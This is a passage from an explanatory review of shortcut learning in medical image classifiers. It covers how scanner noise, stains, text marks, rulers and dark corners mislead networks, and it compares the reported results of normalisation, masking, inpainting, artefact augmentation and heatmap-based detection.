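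Juodelyte and colleagues added Poisson noise to imitate the random arrival of photons. They converted each pixel's value back into an expected photon count, N₀e^(−a), where N₀ is the strength of the source and a is how strongly the body absorbed the beam. They then replaced this count with a random one from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. They set N₀ to 20 million. Where 1% of the beam gets through the body, the expected count is 200,000 and the standard deviation is about 447, or 0.2% of the count. They chose this setting and the one for the filter so that people couldn't see the change.

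The researchers created an artificial correlation between an artefact and the presence of a mass by adding the artefact to 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images that showed a mass, and to none of the others. An ordinary test set had the same correlation. In a reversed test set, every image without a mass had the artefact.

The networks had already been pretrained on one of two collections. ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, while RadImageNet consists of medical images, including CT, MRI and ultrasound but not X-rays. The table shows the AUROC on the reversed test for CT slices, as the correlation in training went from none to its strongest:

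| Artefact | Pretraining | No correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Denoising | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Denoising | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means the network scored the healthy image above the diseased one in 99% of pairs. Invisible smoothing therefore misled the ImageNet networks as much as a printed tag did. On X-rays, a stronger correlation raised the AUROC on the ordinary test but lowered it on the reversed one.

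Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that the tag misled the ImageNet networks more than the RadImageNet ones because letters help to identify some everyday objects, such as computer keyboards. In RadImageNet, such marks aren't consistently linked to any label, so networks may learn to ignore them. This doesn't easily explain the denoising result, where the gap was even larger.

Medical pretraining also didn't help against every artefact. Networks pretrained on either collection relied heavily on Poisson noise in X-rays, but the RadImageNet networks were more robust to it in CT. The noise appears as independent specks in an X-ray but as streaks in a CT slice, because a computer reconstructs the slice from many measurements. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so its networks may not have learned to ignore specks.

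All hospital images contain some noise, but the amount differs between hospitals. Juodelyte and colleagues therefore ran a version for X-rays in which images with a mass had N₀ = 20 million and the others had half that, making the noise in the others about 41% stronger relative to the count. The AUROC on the reversed test fell less than before, so comparing noisy images with noise-free ones probably exaggerates the danger.

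Networks without pretraining tended to label every X-ray as healthy, since 70% of the training images were, so their results hardly changed as the correlation grew. On the CT data, which had equal numbers of each class, they did about as badly as the ImageNet networks. A stable score on a reversed test is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the network can detect the disease.

The training sets were small, with 248 X-rays and 500 CT slices, and each artefact was nearly identical in every image that had it. Real artefacts vary more, as Juodelyte and colleagues acknowledge. In a more realistic test, they used the patient's sex as the confounder for atelectasis, and RadImageNet's advantage was smaller, averaging 0.12 in AUROC.

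### Scanners in mammography

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer using 120,112 examinations from the United States and 16,693 from Britain. A network given only the text that shows the side and angle of each image, with the breast removed, predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.691 on the American images. The team therefore erased everything outside the breast before training their other networks.

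Erasing the marks didn't hide where the images came from. A network could still distinguish American from British examinations with an AUROC of 0.954, although the British women were about six years older on average, which might help a network identify the country. It could also distinguish two scanner models from the same manufacturer, the Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions, with an AUROC of 0.978. Tsue and colleagues attribute the difference between scanners to subtle features such as contrast and brightness. These results support the lesson from Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays more directly than the heatmaps in that study do.

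Cancer was more common in images from the newer scanner, the Dimensions, than in those from the older Selenia. The rates were 1.1% and 0.5% in the American screening examinations used for training, and 57% and 28% in the British collection, whose curators had included far more cancers than screening normally finds.

Tsue and colleagues found that their network generally gave Dimensions images higher scores. They then compared the AUROC in two subsets. The first combined cancers from the Dimensions with healthy cases from the Selenia, so the scanner effect would help the network tell them apart. The second combined cancers from the Selenia with healthy cases from the Dimensions. The AUROC was higher in the first subset by 0.083 for the American images and 0.102 for the British ones. The American figure is imprecise because the test set had only 14 cancers from the Selenia.

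These gaps are modest for a signal that is so easy to detect. When Tsue and colleagues tried to identify the scanner from the cancer network's internal features, the AUROC was only 0.680, so the network had kept much less information about the scanner than the images contained.

As with some of the scale bars, a shift in scores between scanners can cause false alarms or missed cancers at a fixed cut-off even if it doesn't lower the AUROC on either one. Tsue and colleagues note that each scanner might need its own cut-off.

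### Stains and scanners in pathology

Developers in pathology now often start from a foundation model pretrained on huge numbers of tissue images. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a model may still be sensitive to technical differences between laboratories, despite the variety of its training images. Pretraining usually happens without diagnostic labels, using methods designed to capture any differences between images, including technical ones.

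De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches, small squares cut from images of slides. The patches covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centres. A foundation model converts each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and patches that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

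R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same medical centre)

Both counts are totals over all the patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the medical centre does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.84.

A model's embeddings can still contain information about the centre when its index is above 1. A simple classifier identified the centre from Virchow2's embeddings with 96% accuracy and the cancer type with 79%. For Phikon-v2 the figures were 99% and 83%. Cancer type is at some disadvantage in this comparison, because some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify it, while the stain and the scanner affect every patch.

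De Jong and colleagues also showed that the centre contributed to errors. They classified each patch by the labels of its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For the two cancers with images from all five centres, 20% of these neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre as the patch.

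Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 models, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 centres, and found weaknesses in every model. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

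Larger models with more varied training data did better in this comparison, as did models trained on both images and text. But size seems to help only up to a point. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models on eleven kinds of realistic image changes. All twelve were more robust than ordinary image networks, but mid-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

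Comparing medical centres can't fully separate the effect of equipment from differences between patients. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, avoided this problem by scanning the same slides on five scanners. They trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from a foundation model's embeddings, then tested it on slides from other patients. Across eight foundation models, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 100%, compared with 20% for guessing.

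They also trained networks to predict outcomes for patients with bowel cancer. They applied these networks to several images from each patient, including the five scans and an image of another slice of the same tumour that a British laboratory had prepared. With six of the foundation models, two images of the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. The figure was about 86% with Phikon-v2 and about 80% with Hibou-L, so differences in preparation or scanning changed a patient's predicted outcome in up to a fifth of comparisons.

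The ranking of the models may depend on the task. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models in nearly the same order on three benchmarks. However, Henriksen and colleagues found that Hibou-L was the least consistent model when predicting survival but among the more consistent when predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. A developer can't safely rely on a general ranking without testing the models on the intended task.

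### What normalisation changes and what it leaves

Normalisation adjusts images so that their colours or brightness match a common standard. For a greyscale image, a simple method subtracts the average brightness from every pixel and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose scanner A's images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, while scanner B's have an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 30. A pixel with a brightness of 120 from A and one of 160 from B both become 1.

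Normalisation removes differences in overall brightness and contrast but leaves differences in noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on scanner A and 3 on scanner B, it becomes 0.05 and 0.10 after normalisation. Scanner B's images are then twice as noisy as scanner A's, and a network could still identify them. Differences in sharpness and traces of compression also remain.

Stain normalisation is more elaborate because two dyes contribute to the colour of each pixel. Many methods start from the optical density, −log₁₀(I/I₀), where I₀ is the light entering the tissue and I is the light that gets through. The densities of the two dyes add up, so in each colour channel:

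optical density = h × (density of haematoxylin) + e × (density of eosin)

The software estimates the two dyes' characteristic colours from the slide, calculates the amounts of dye, h and e, at every pixel, and rebuilds the picture with the dye colours of a reference slide. Some versions also rescale h and e to match the reference.

Because these methods aim to preserve tissue structure, they also preserve technical differences that affect structure, such as blur or slice thickness. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* warns that these methods may also over-correct slides with extreme staining or exposure, which can damage information about cell shape.

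Another approach corrects the embeddings instead of the pixels. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* recommends ComBat, a statistical method that shifts and rescales each feature so its average and spread match across sites. In principle, ComBat can correct differences in sharpness or grain that colour normalisation misses, if they affect the embeddings consistently.

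*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with correction of the embeddings and still found that performance dropped across medical centres. Henriksen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which embeddings remained dependent on the individual slide after stain normalisation. But these corrections substantially reduce hospital-related errors, according to BIFOLD, and don't require retraining the foundation model.

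### When a correction removes signs of disease

Colour, brightness and texture also carry information about disease. Cancer cells often have unusually dark nuclei, fluid around the lungs makes a chest X-ray whiter, and dermatologists look for blue-grey areas in a mole. Subtracting an X-ray's average brightness can therefore hide some of the whitening caused by the fluid. Smoothing away a scanner's noise can erase fine lines or tiny specks that matter for the diagnosis.

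The risk is greater when hospitals differ in how many of their patients have the disease. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature measures how dark the nuclei are. It is 10 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, and the scanners have no effect on it. At hospital A 80% of the samples are cancerous, and at hospital B 20% are, so the averages are 8 and 2. A correction that subtracts each hospital's average gives these values:

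| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, before correction | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy, before correction | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer, after correction | 2 | 8 |
| Healthy, after correction | −8 | −2 |

The correction has shrunk the gap between a cancer at hospital A and healthy tissue at hospital B from 10 to 4, and created a difference of 6 between identical cancers at the two hospitals. ComBat can reduce this problem in a training set by accounting for known diagnoses when it estimates the differences between sites, but a new patient's diagnosis is not yet known.

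De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely remove the influence of medical centres from a finished model. Patients differ between centres, they argue, so features that indicate the centre probably overlap with features that indicate disease. This is the same problem described earlier for lesion colour and skin tone.

Scanning the same tissue on different scanners partly avoids this difficulty. Any difference between the images must be technical, so a developer can train a network to ignore it without guessing which differences are biological. Henriksen and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training error whenever scans of the same tissue produced different features or predictions. They left the foundation models unchanged.

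When Virchow2 was used to predict spread to the lymph nodes, the penalty raised agreement between images of the same patient from 83% to 97% and the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Removing the scanner's influence therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and here it probably helped the network base its predictions on the tissue.

As Henriksen and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty, predictions kept becoming more consistent, but beyond a certain point they became less accurate. In the extreme case, a network could be perfectly consistent by giving every patient the same score, which would make it useless. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, so developers need separate data to choose it.

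Training the foundation models further may give similar benefits. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that doing this with ten models raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their results on other tasks, with no observed trade-off. This index is a later version from Kömen and colleagues' benchmark, so the figures aren't comparable with Virchow2's 1.2. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also recommends using matched images to improve models after pretraining.

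Matched images are easier to obtain in pathology than in most of medicine. A laboratory can scan one glass slide on five machines, and a dermatologist can photograph a mole with two dermoscopes. Repeating a chest X-ray or a mammogram on several machines would expose the patient to extra radiation, and the patient's position and breathing would change between images.

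## Removing artefacts from the image

Developers can edit an artefact out of an image before giving the image to a classifier. They can also do the opposite and add the artefact to images of every class, so that it no longer indicates the diagnosis. Most of these remedies leave the classifier's design unchanged, but all of them require some knowledge in advance:

| Remedy | What developers need to know | What goes in | What comes out |
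|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Roughly where the lesion is | Whole image | A smaller picture around the lesion |
| Masking | The outline of the lesion or organ | Image and outline | The lesion on a blank background |
| Inpainting | The outline of the artefact | Image and outline | A whole image with plausible tissue in the gap |
| Text removal | The text's colour, contrast or position | Image | The image with its text covered or filled in |
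| Adding the artefact | What the artefact looks like | Training images and examples of the artefact | Training images of every class with the artefact |
| Learned removal | Roughly how large the artefact is | Training images and labels | Images with small, highly predictive areas repainted |

### Cropping and masking

Cropping removes anything near the edge of the image, but it also tends to enlarge the lesion in the network's input, as in the study of skin markings. Masking blanks everything outside the lesion's outline and keeps the lesion at its original size.

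Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, trained one network to outline skin lesions and used its outlines to remove the surrounding skin. They then trained classifiers to distinguish melanomas from nevi, using either whole images or lesions alone. The training images came from the 2017 ISIC challenge or from HAM10000, a collection from Austria and Australia with fewer artefacts. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, over five training runs:

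| Training images | Test images | Whole image | Lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same source | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | Other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC 2017 | Same source | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| ISIC 2017 | Other sources | 77.6% | 78.2% |

Masking lowered performance by two to three percentage points on images from the same source, as would be expected if the surrounding skin contained cues that work only within one collection. On images from other sources, masking helped the HAM10000 classifiers a lot but barely helped the ISIC ones.

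Most of the large gain came from a Portuguese hospital's collection in which nearly all the images have black corners. On these images, the HAM10000 classifiers trained on whole images had a specificity of only 30.9%. When Maron and colleagues cropped the corners away by hand, specificity rose to 65.8% and sensitivity fell only from 95.5% to 93.5%. The same cropping lowered the ISIC classifiers' sensitivity from 82.0% to 67.5% and raised their specificity only from 85.4% to 89.4%. These classifiers may have been using black corners as a sign of melanoma, or the cropping may have removed useful parts of the lesions.

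Masking also depends on the quality of the lesion outlines. On images from two German hospitals, masking lowered balanced accuracy by about five points for both kinds of classifier. Maron and colleagues suspect that poor outlines were the cause, but they had no expert outlines to check them against.

### Filling in text and calipers on ultrasound images

Cropping and masking don't work for the text and calipers on fetal ultrasound images, because these marks lie on top of the anatomy. Mikolaj and colleagues instead compared six ways of replacing them. Four began by detecting yellow pixels, since all the marks on the anatomy in their training images were yellow. They then replaced the marks as follows:

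- **Black boxes** covered each mark with a rectangle.
- **Noise** gave the marked pixels random values close to the average of their neighbours.
- **Interpolation** blended the values on either side of the gap.
- **Fast marching** filled the gap from its edge inwards.

The other two methods were networks that redrew the whole image. One, a U-Net, was trained on images already cleaned by interpolation. The other, a generative adversarial network (GAN), was trained on cleaned images onto which Mikolaj and colleagues had pasted marks at random.

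They trained the view classifier on images cleaned by each method and tested it on unmarked images, both from the same national screening programme and from another country:

| Treatment of training images | Accuracy, same programme | Accuracy, another country |
|---|---|---|
| Marks left in | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Noise | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 93.7% | 80.3% |
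| Fast marching | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| GAN | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| U-Net | 93.8% | 79.4% |

Simple interpolation worked as well as the U-Net and slightly better than the GAN. Mikolaj and colleagues point out that the simple methods change only the pixels under the marks, while the networks also alter intact tissue.

Removing the marks corrected the error they caused within the programme, but none of the methods improved accuracy on the foreign images. These included scans from earlier in pregnancy and a different mix of other views, so marks were only one of several differences. When 23% of the training images had no marks originally, the classifier trained without any cleaning was the most accurate on the foreign images, at 84.7%. The six trained on cleaned images scored between 80.9% and 83.1%, but the difference was statistically significant only for black boxes and the U-Net.

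### Adding the artefact to every class

Removing an object can leave a visible trace, so Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues proposed adding artefacts instead, a method they call targeted data augmentation. During training, they pasted a ruler or a black frame into each image with probability p, whatever its diagnosis. They varied the size and angle of the artefacts and kept separate examples for testing.

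In the invented skin clinic described earlier, rulers appeared beside 60% of melanomas and 10% of moles, so a ruler multiplied the odds of melanoma by 6. If developers paste a ruler into a random half of all the images, rulers appear in 80% of melanoma images and 55% of mole images, and a ruler multiplies the odds by only 1.45. But the share of images without a ruler halves for both groups, from 40% to 20% for melanomas and from 90% to 45% for moles, so the lack of a ruler still multiplies the odds by 0.44.

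This holds for any p below 1, because random pasting shrinks both groups of ruler-free images by the same factor. With p = 1, every image has a ruler, so rulers can't help the network tell the groups apart, but it never trains on images without one. Developers who have counted the rulers could instead paste rulers into 56% of the moles without one, so that 60% of both groups have a ruler. This would work only if the network couldn't distinguish pasted rulers from real ones, since otherwise a pasted ruler would become a sign of a benign mole.

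Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues then repeated the earlier pasting test on networks trained this way, using black frames as well as rulers. The table compares ordinary training to training with p = 0.5. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was measured on the unaltered test images.

| Artefact | Network | Changed predictions, before | Changed predictions, after | F1, before | F1, after |
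|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Black frame | EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Black frame | Vision Transformer | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Ruler | DenseNet121 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Ruler | EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Ruler | Vision Transformer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

Before augmentation, a black frame changed two thirds of the Vision Transformer's predictions, all from benign to malignant. Augmentation nearly eliminated this effect without lowering the F1 score. It worked similarly well for black frames in DenseNet121.

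The other results are weaker. EfficientNet-B2 lost 7.5 points of F1 but improved only modestly on frames, and the Vision Transformer lost 8.6 points when trained with rulers. The paper describes the increase in error as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with these losses. Its headline reductions for frames (38-fold, 2.7-fold and 57-fold) also use whichever p worked best for each network. With rulers at p = 0.75, the Vision Transformer changed 3.9% of its predictions, more than without augmentation. The figures appear to come from single training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

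### Dark corners: removal compared with training

Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) compared removal and addition using the dark corners of some dermoscopic photographs. They trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, and tested it on 4,124 images with them. For removal, they inpainted the corners of the test images using fast marching or a second method. For addition, they trained two more networks on the same training images with artificial dark corners, either hard-edged or blurred at the border like real ones.

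The differences were greatest for the largest corners, which appeared in 423 melanomas and 423 other lesions. The filled corners in this table are those from fast marching:

| Corners in training | Corners in test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left in | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| None | Filled | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged | Left in | 96% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Blurred | Left in | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |
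| Hard-edged | Filled | 65% | 62% | 0.71 |

The first network labelled almost every image with large dark corners as melanoma. Its training images had no dark corners, so it can't have learned a correlation between the two. It may have treated the corners like dark pigment, which is common in melanomas.

Pewton and colleagues recommend further work on adding corners rather than removing them by inpainting, because inpainting requires more computation and brought only marginal gains overall. For large corners, however, filling them in worked better than training with blurred corners, and combining both approaches gave the highest AUROC. Training with blurred corners alone raised specificity to 80%, but the network missed about 258 of the 423 melanomas and its AUROC rose only slightly. For medium-sized corners, adding blurred ones gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for filling. For small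 corners, neither approach made much difference.

Dark corners can explain only part of the errors. The first network had an AUROC of 0.88 on validation images without corners and 0.61 on the whole test set. Filling the corners raised the test AUROC only to 0.65. The test images probably differed from the training images in other ways, since Pewton and colleagues had combined several collections to balance the classes. Real corners aren't uniformly black. Increasing the contrast revealed faint patterns, probably light leaking from the dermoscope's lamps, which artificial corners don't reproduce.

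### Learned removal of small shortcuts

The methods above require developers to know what the artefact is. Müller and colleagues tried to avoid this by placing a "lens" in front of the classifier. The lens consists of two networks. One produces a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other produces a replacement image R. The classifier receives

I′ = A × R + (1 − A) × I

where I is the original image. Where A is 0 the pixel stays the same, and where A is 1 the replacement takes over.

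Training adjusts the classifier to lower its error and the lens to raise it, so the lens learns to repaint whatever helps the classifier most. A penalty stops the lens from repainting everything:

penalty = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ

The penalty is zero if the lens repaints no more than a share ρ of the image. With ρ = 2.5%, repainting 10% of the image gives a penalty of 0.075. Müller and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 15 before adding it to the training error. They also gave the classifier unaltered copies of the images. Without these, the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens had removed it, the lens then stopped removing it, and the cycle began again.

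One test used small everyday photographs with dots added, in a different colour for each of ten classes. Accuracy on clean photographs was 75.1% after training without dots, 28.5% after training with them, and 70.5% after training with both the dots and the lens. In another test, a logo marked one of two similar kinds of bird, and the lens raised accuracy on clean images from 51.9%, close to guessing, to 74.1%. For a text watermark across the whole picture, the lens raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%.

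Using the lens requires an assumption about the artefact's size instead of knowledge of its appearance. In a similar test where the position of a dot revealed the class, the best ρ was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that the dot covered. Much larger values let the lens alter so much of the image that the classifier did poorly on the original images. A lens could also erase the small lung tumours mentioned earlier.

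For chest X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumonia, Müller and colleagues set ρ to 0.25%, which is about 125 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or roughly an 11-by-11 square. They had no X-rays without shortcuts to test on, so they relied on heatmaps, which shifted from text in the corners towards the lungs.

Pewton and colleagues' results show why this is weak evidence. After training with hard-edged artificial corners, the brightest parts of the heatmaps for images with large dark corners moved from the corners to the area containing the lesion, but the network still labelled 87% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma.

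### Is the rest of the image clean?

Painting over a ruler assumes that the remaining background gives nothing away. To test this, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, hid the lesion and kept everything else. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and removed information in stages:

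- They blacked out the lesion, leaving its silhouette.
- They covered the silhouette with a black rectangle, which hid the border but still showed the lesion's size.
- They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which covered about 70% of the picture.

They trained and tested a separate network on each version. Performance fell at each stage, but even with the largest rectangle the networks did much better than chance. The networks also exceeded the AUROC of 0.67 achieved by 157 German dermatologists who had judged complete photographs, but the dermatologists saw different images, so chance is the fairer comparison. As a check, completely black images gave an AUROC of 0.50. Networks given only the diagnostic structures that experts had marked inside the lesions did worse than those given only the surrounding skin.

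The effect persisted when Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so at least some of the cues were common to both collections. They attribute the effect to artefacts such as rulers, ink and dark corners, and consider it unlikely that the remaining skin contained useful medical information, because dermatologists' scoring rules don't use it. But those rules concern the lesion, and Maron and colleagues note that lesions on aged or sun-damaged skin carry a higher risk of cancer. A network could detect such skin around the rectangle. The rectangle's size could also reveal something about the lesion, since the largest lesions still needed a bigger rectangle. The experiment therefore shows that the background predicts the diagnosis, but not how much of this is due to artefacts.

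In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks to detect five conditions from whole images, images without the lungs, or only the lungs. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered most of the heart.

Networks trained and tested with the rectangle in place had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For pneumonia, a simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60, so those facts don't fully explain the result. Networks trained on whole images also did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs. Networks could detect pneumonia at better than chance until the mask covered the entire image.

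Some conditions can be visible outside the lungs, such as fluid around them or an enlarged heart between them. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, including an enlarged heart. The networks were probably relying on features that a radiologist wouldn't use.

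On X-rays from NIH-CXR14, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if the cues they had learned were specific to PadChest. But this test used complete X-rays, which those networks had never been trained on. Networks trained on images showing only the lungs also did poorly, probably for the same reason.

### When the artefact overlaps the lesion

Masking out everything except the lesion leaves any hair or ruler that crosses it. Inpainting can remove these objects, but it replaces them with invented tissue. If a ruler covers part of a melanoma's irregular border, the software may draw a smooth border instead, and a lesion labelled malignant would then look benign.

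Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, make a similar objection to image generators, which can alter a lesion's border or pigment in ways no automatic check would catch. Their method copies the lesion exactly and replaces the surrounding skin with synthetic skin of various tones. This should stop a melanoma classifier from relying on the background, but it requires an outline of every lesion. To avoid drawing outlines by hand, they took heatmaps from a classifier already trained on HAM10000 and treated the brightest areas as the lesion.

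A recurring ruler in the upper right corner of the HAM10000 images interfered with this process. Its sharp edges produced a strong response in the heatmaps, so the mask could include the ruler as part of the lesion. The method would then have kept the ruler while replacing the skin, making the ruler one of the few things that stayed the same across versions of an image.

Attia and Mukherjee solved this by setting the heatmap to zero in the top-right corner of every image before creating the mask, whether or not the corner contained a ruler. The corner spans 30% of the image's height and 40% of its width, which is 12% of its area. This fix would miss a ruler elsewhere and cut off any part of a lesion that extended into the corner. They acknowledge that the zone is specific to HAM10000.

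Even after this correction, the masks were rough. Their overlap with dermatologists' outlines (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) averaged 0.42, compared with 0.55 for a standard method that separates dark pixels from light ones. In 52% of the images examined, more than 40% of the heatmap's total strength lay near the edge of the picture. A heatmap shows what the classifier uses, so it is least suitable for outlining the lesion when the classifier relies on other parts of the image.

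The classifier trained on repainted images still became less sensitive to the background. When Attia and Mukherjee replaced the skin in test images, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for a classifier trained on unedited images. Random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones worked equally well. The test images were made with the same masks and repainting method as the training images, which probably favoured the classifier trained on repainted images. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% for the one trained on unedited images.

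### When the edit itself predicts the label

An edit can become a new artefact if images of one class are edited more often than images of the other. If a clinic marks mostly melanomas with ink and developers paint over the ink, the slightly blurred skin left behind becomes a sign of melanoma. Black boxes placed over marks still show where the marks were, which may be why they helped least of the six methods for ultrasound images.

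Filling an area with a uniform colour is also risky. An early version of CAMEO replaced the skin with one flat colour. Its accuracy was 78.7% on ordinary test images and 56.4% on images with repainted, textured skin, while the final version scored 83.6% and 81.0%. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a shortcut. Texture may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the final version, unlike the early one, also treated both classes alike.

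The shape of a mask can reveal the label even when its contents don't. Sourget and colleagues found this with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. Doctors look mainly at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and in particular at how large the hollow at its centre is relative to the whole disc. The disc's size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

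Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those trained and tested on images without it, which initially suggested that the networks used the right evidence. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the masks in the test images of only one class. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the visible area, although enlarging the mask also exposed a little more of the eye. Disc size varies between populations, so such a network could make more errors in some groups than in others.

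Small differences in how a lesion is outlined can also affect a classifier's accuracy. When Maron and colleagues replaced the automatic outlines of the Portuguese images with a dermatologist's, the specificity of the ISIC classifiers fell from 82.4% to 63.2%, with almost no change in sensitivity. The classifiers had trained only on automatic outlines, which may have smoother edges or include more skin. Developers therefore need to prepare new images in exactly the same way as the training images. They can also test for leaks by training a classifier on the masks alone, although a lesion's outline is partly a legitimate sign of melanoma.

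### When there is no region to edit

Masking can't remove a diffuse artefact. After Tsue and colleagues erased everything outside the breast in mammograms, a network could still distinguish two scanner models. Learned removal has the same limitation because it penalises changes to the whole picture, and Müller and colleagues leave global shortcuts such as lighting to future work. Diffuse artefacts are also harder to detect. Sourget and colleagues warn that heatmaps explain one image at a time and may not reveal a scanner's characteristic noise.

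Adding an artefact doesn't require an outline of it, so developers can randomly vary the brightness, colour or noise of every training image. The variation has to match the real differences between devices. Sourget and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of their training images, but their networks could still classify X-rays without lungs. Bissoto and colleagues shifted the colours of theirs by up to 20%, and their networks could still classify skin images without lesions. Neither change would hide differences in noise or sharpness, and colour normalisation doesn't remove them either.

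## Finding and suppressing artefacts inside the model

Editing images usually requires developers to know which artefact they are dealing with. They can instead examine a trained network's activations, which can reveal an artefact that nobody suspected, and then reduce the network's response to it without editing any image.

### What a heatmap can and can't show

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, make heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the network's output, such as the score for melanoma, and divides this score among the neurons of the last layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. In its simplest form, the share that neuron k passes to neuron j in the layer below is

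R(j←k) = R(k) × a(j)w(j,k) ÷ Σ a(j)w(j,k)

where R is relevance, a(j) is the activation of neuron j, w(j,k) is the weight of the connection, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed k. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 receives an input of 2 from one neuron and 1 from another, they get relevances of 4 and 2.

A heatmap makes a compact artefact easy to recognise if someone looks at an image that contains it. An artefact may appear in only a few hundred of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 collection.

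A brightness artefact is harder to find because it has no outline. If a network relies on the extra brightness of certain X-rays, the heatmap may highlight any part of the image, including the heart. A heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not which of their properties did, so a highlighted heart could mean that the network used its size or its brightness.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts heatmaps into groups, so that people don't have to look at them one by one. Anders and colleagues extended an earlier version to work on very large datasets. It has five steps:

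1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other, and link each one to those most like it.
3. Use these links to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, so that closely linked heatmaps have similar coordinates.
4. Group the heatmaps by their coordinates and plot them in two dimensions.
5. Look at the images in any group that stands apart.

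Anders and colleagues also added a score for how cleanly the groups separate, which helps developers with hundreds of classes decide which to inspect first. Pahde and colleagues advise analysing one class at a time, because otherwise the groups may simply match the diagnoses.

SpRAy was applied to a ResNet50, a widely used image network, trained on ISIC 2019. Among the melanoma images, those with a dermoscope's black circle formed their own groups, while those with rulers were scattered across the whole plot.

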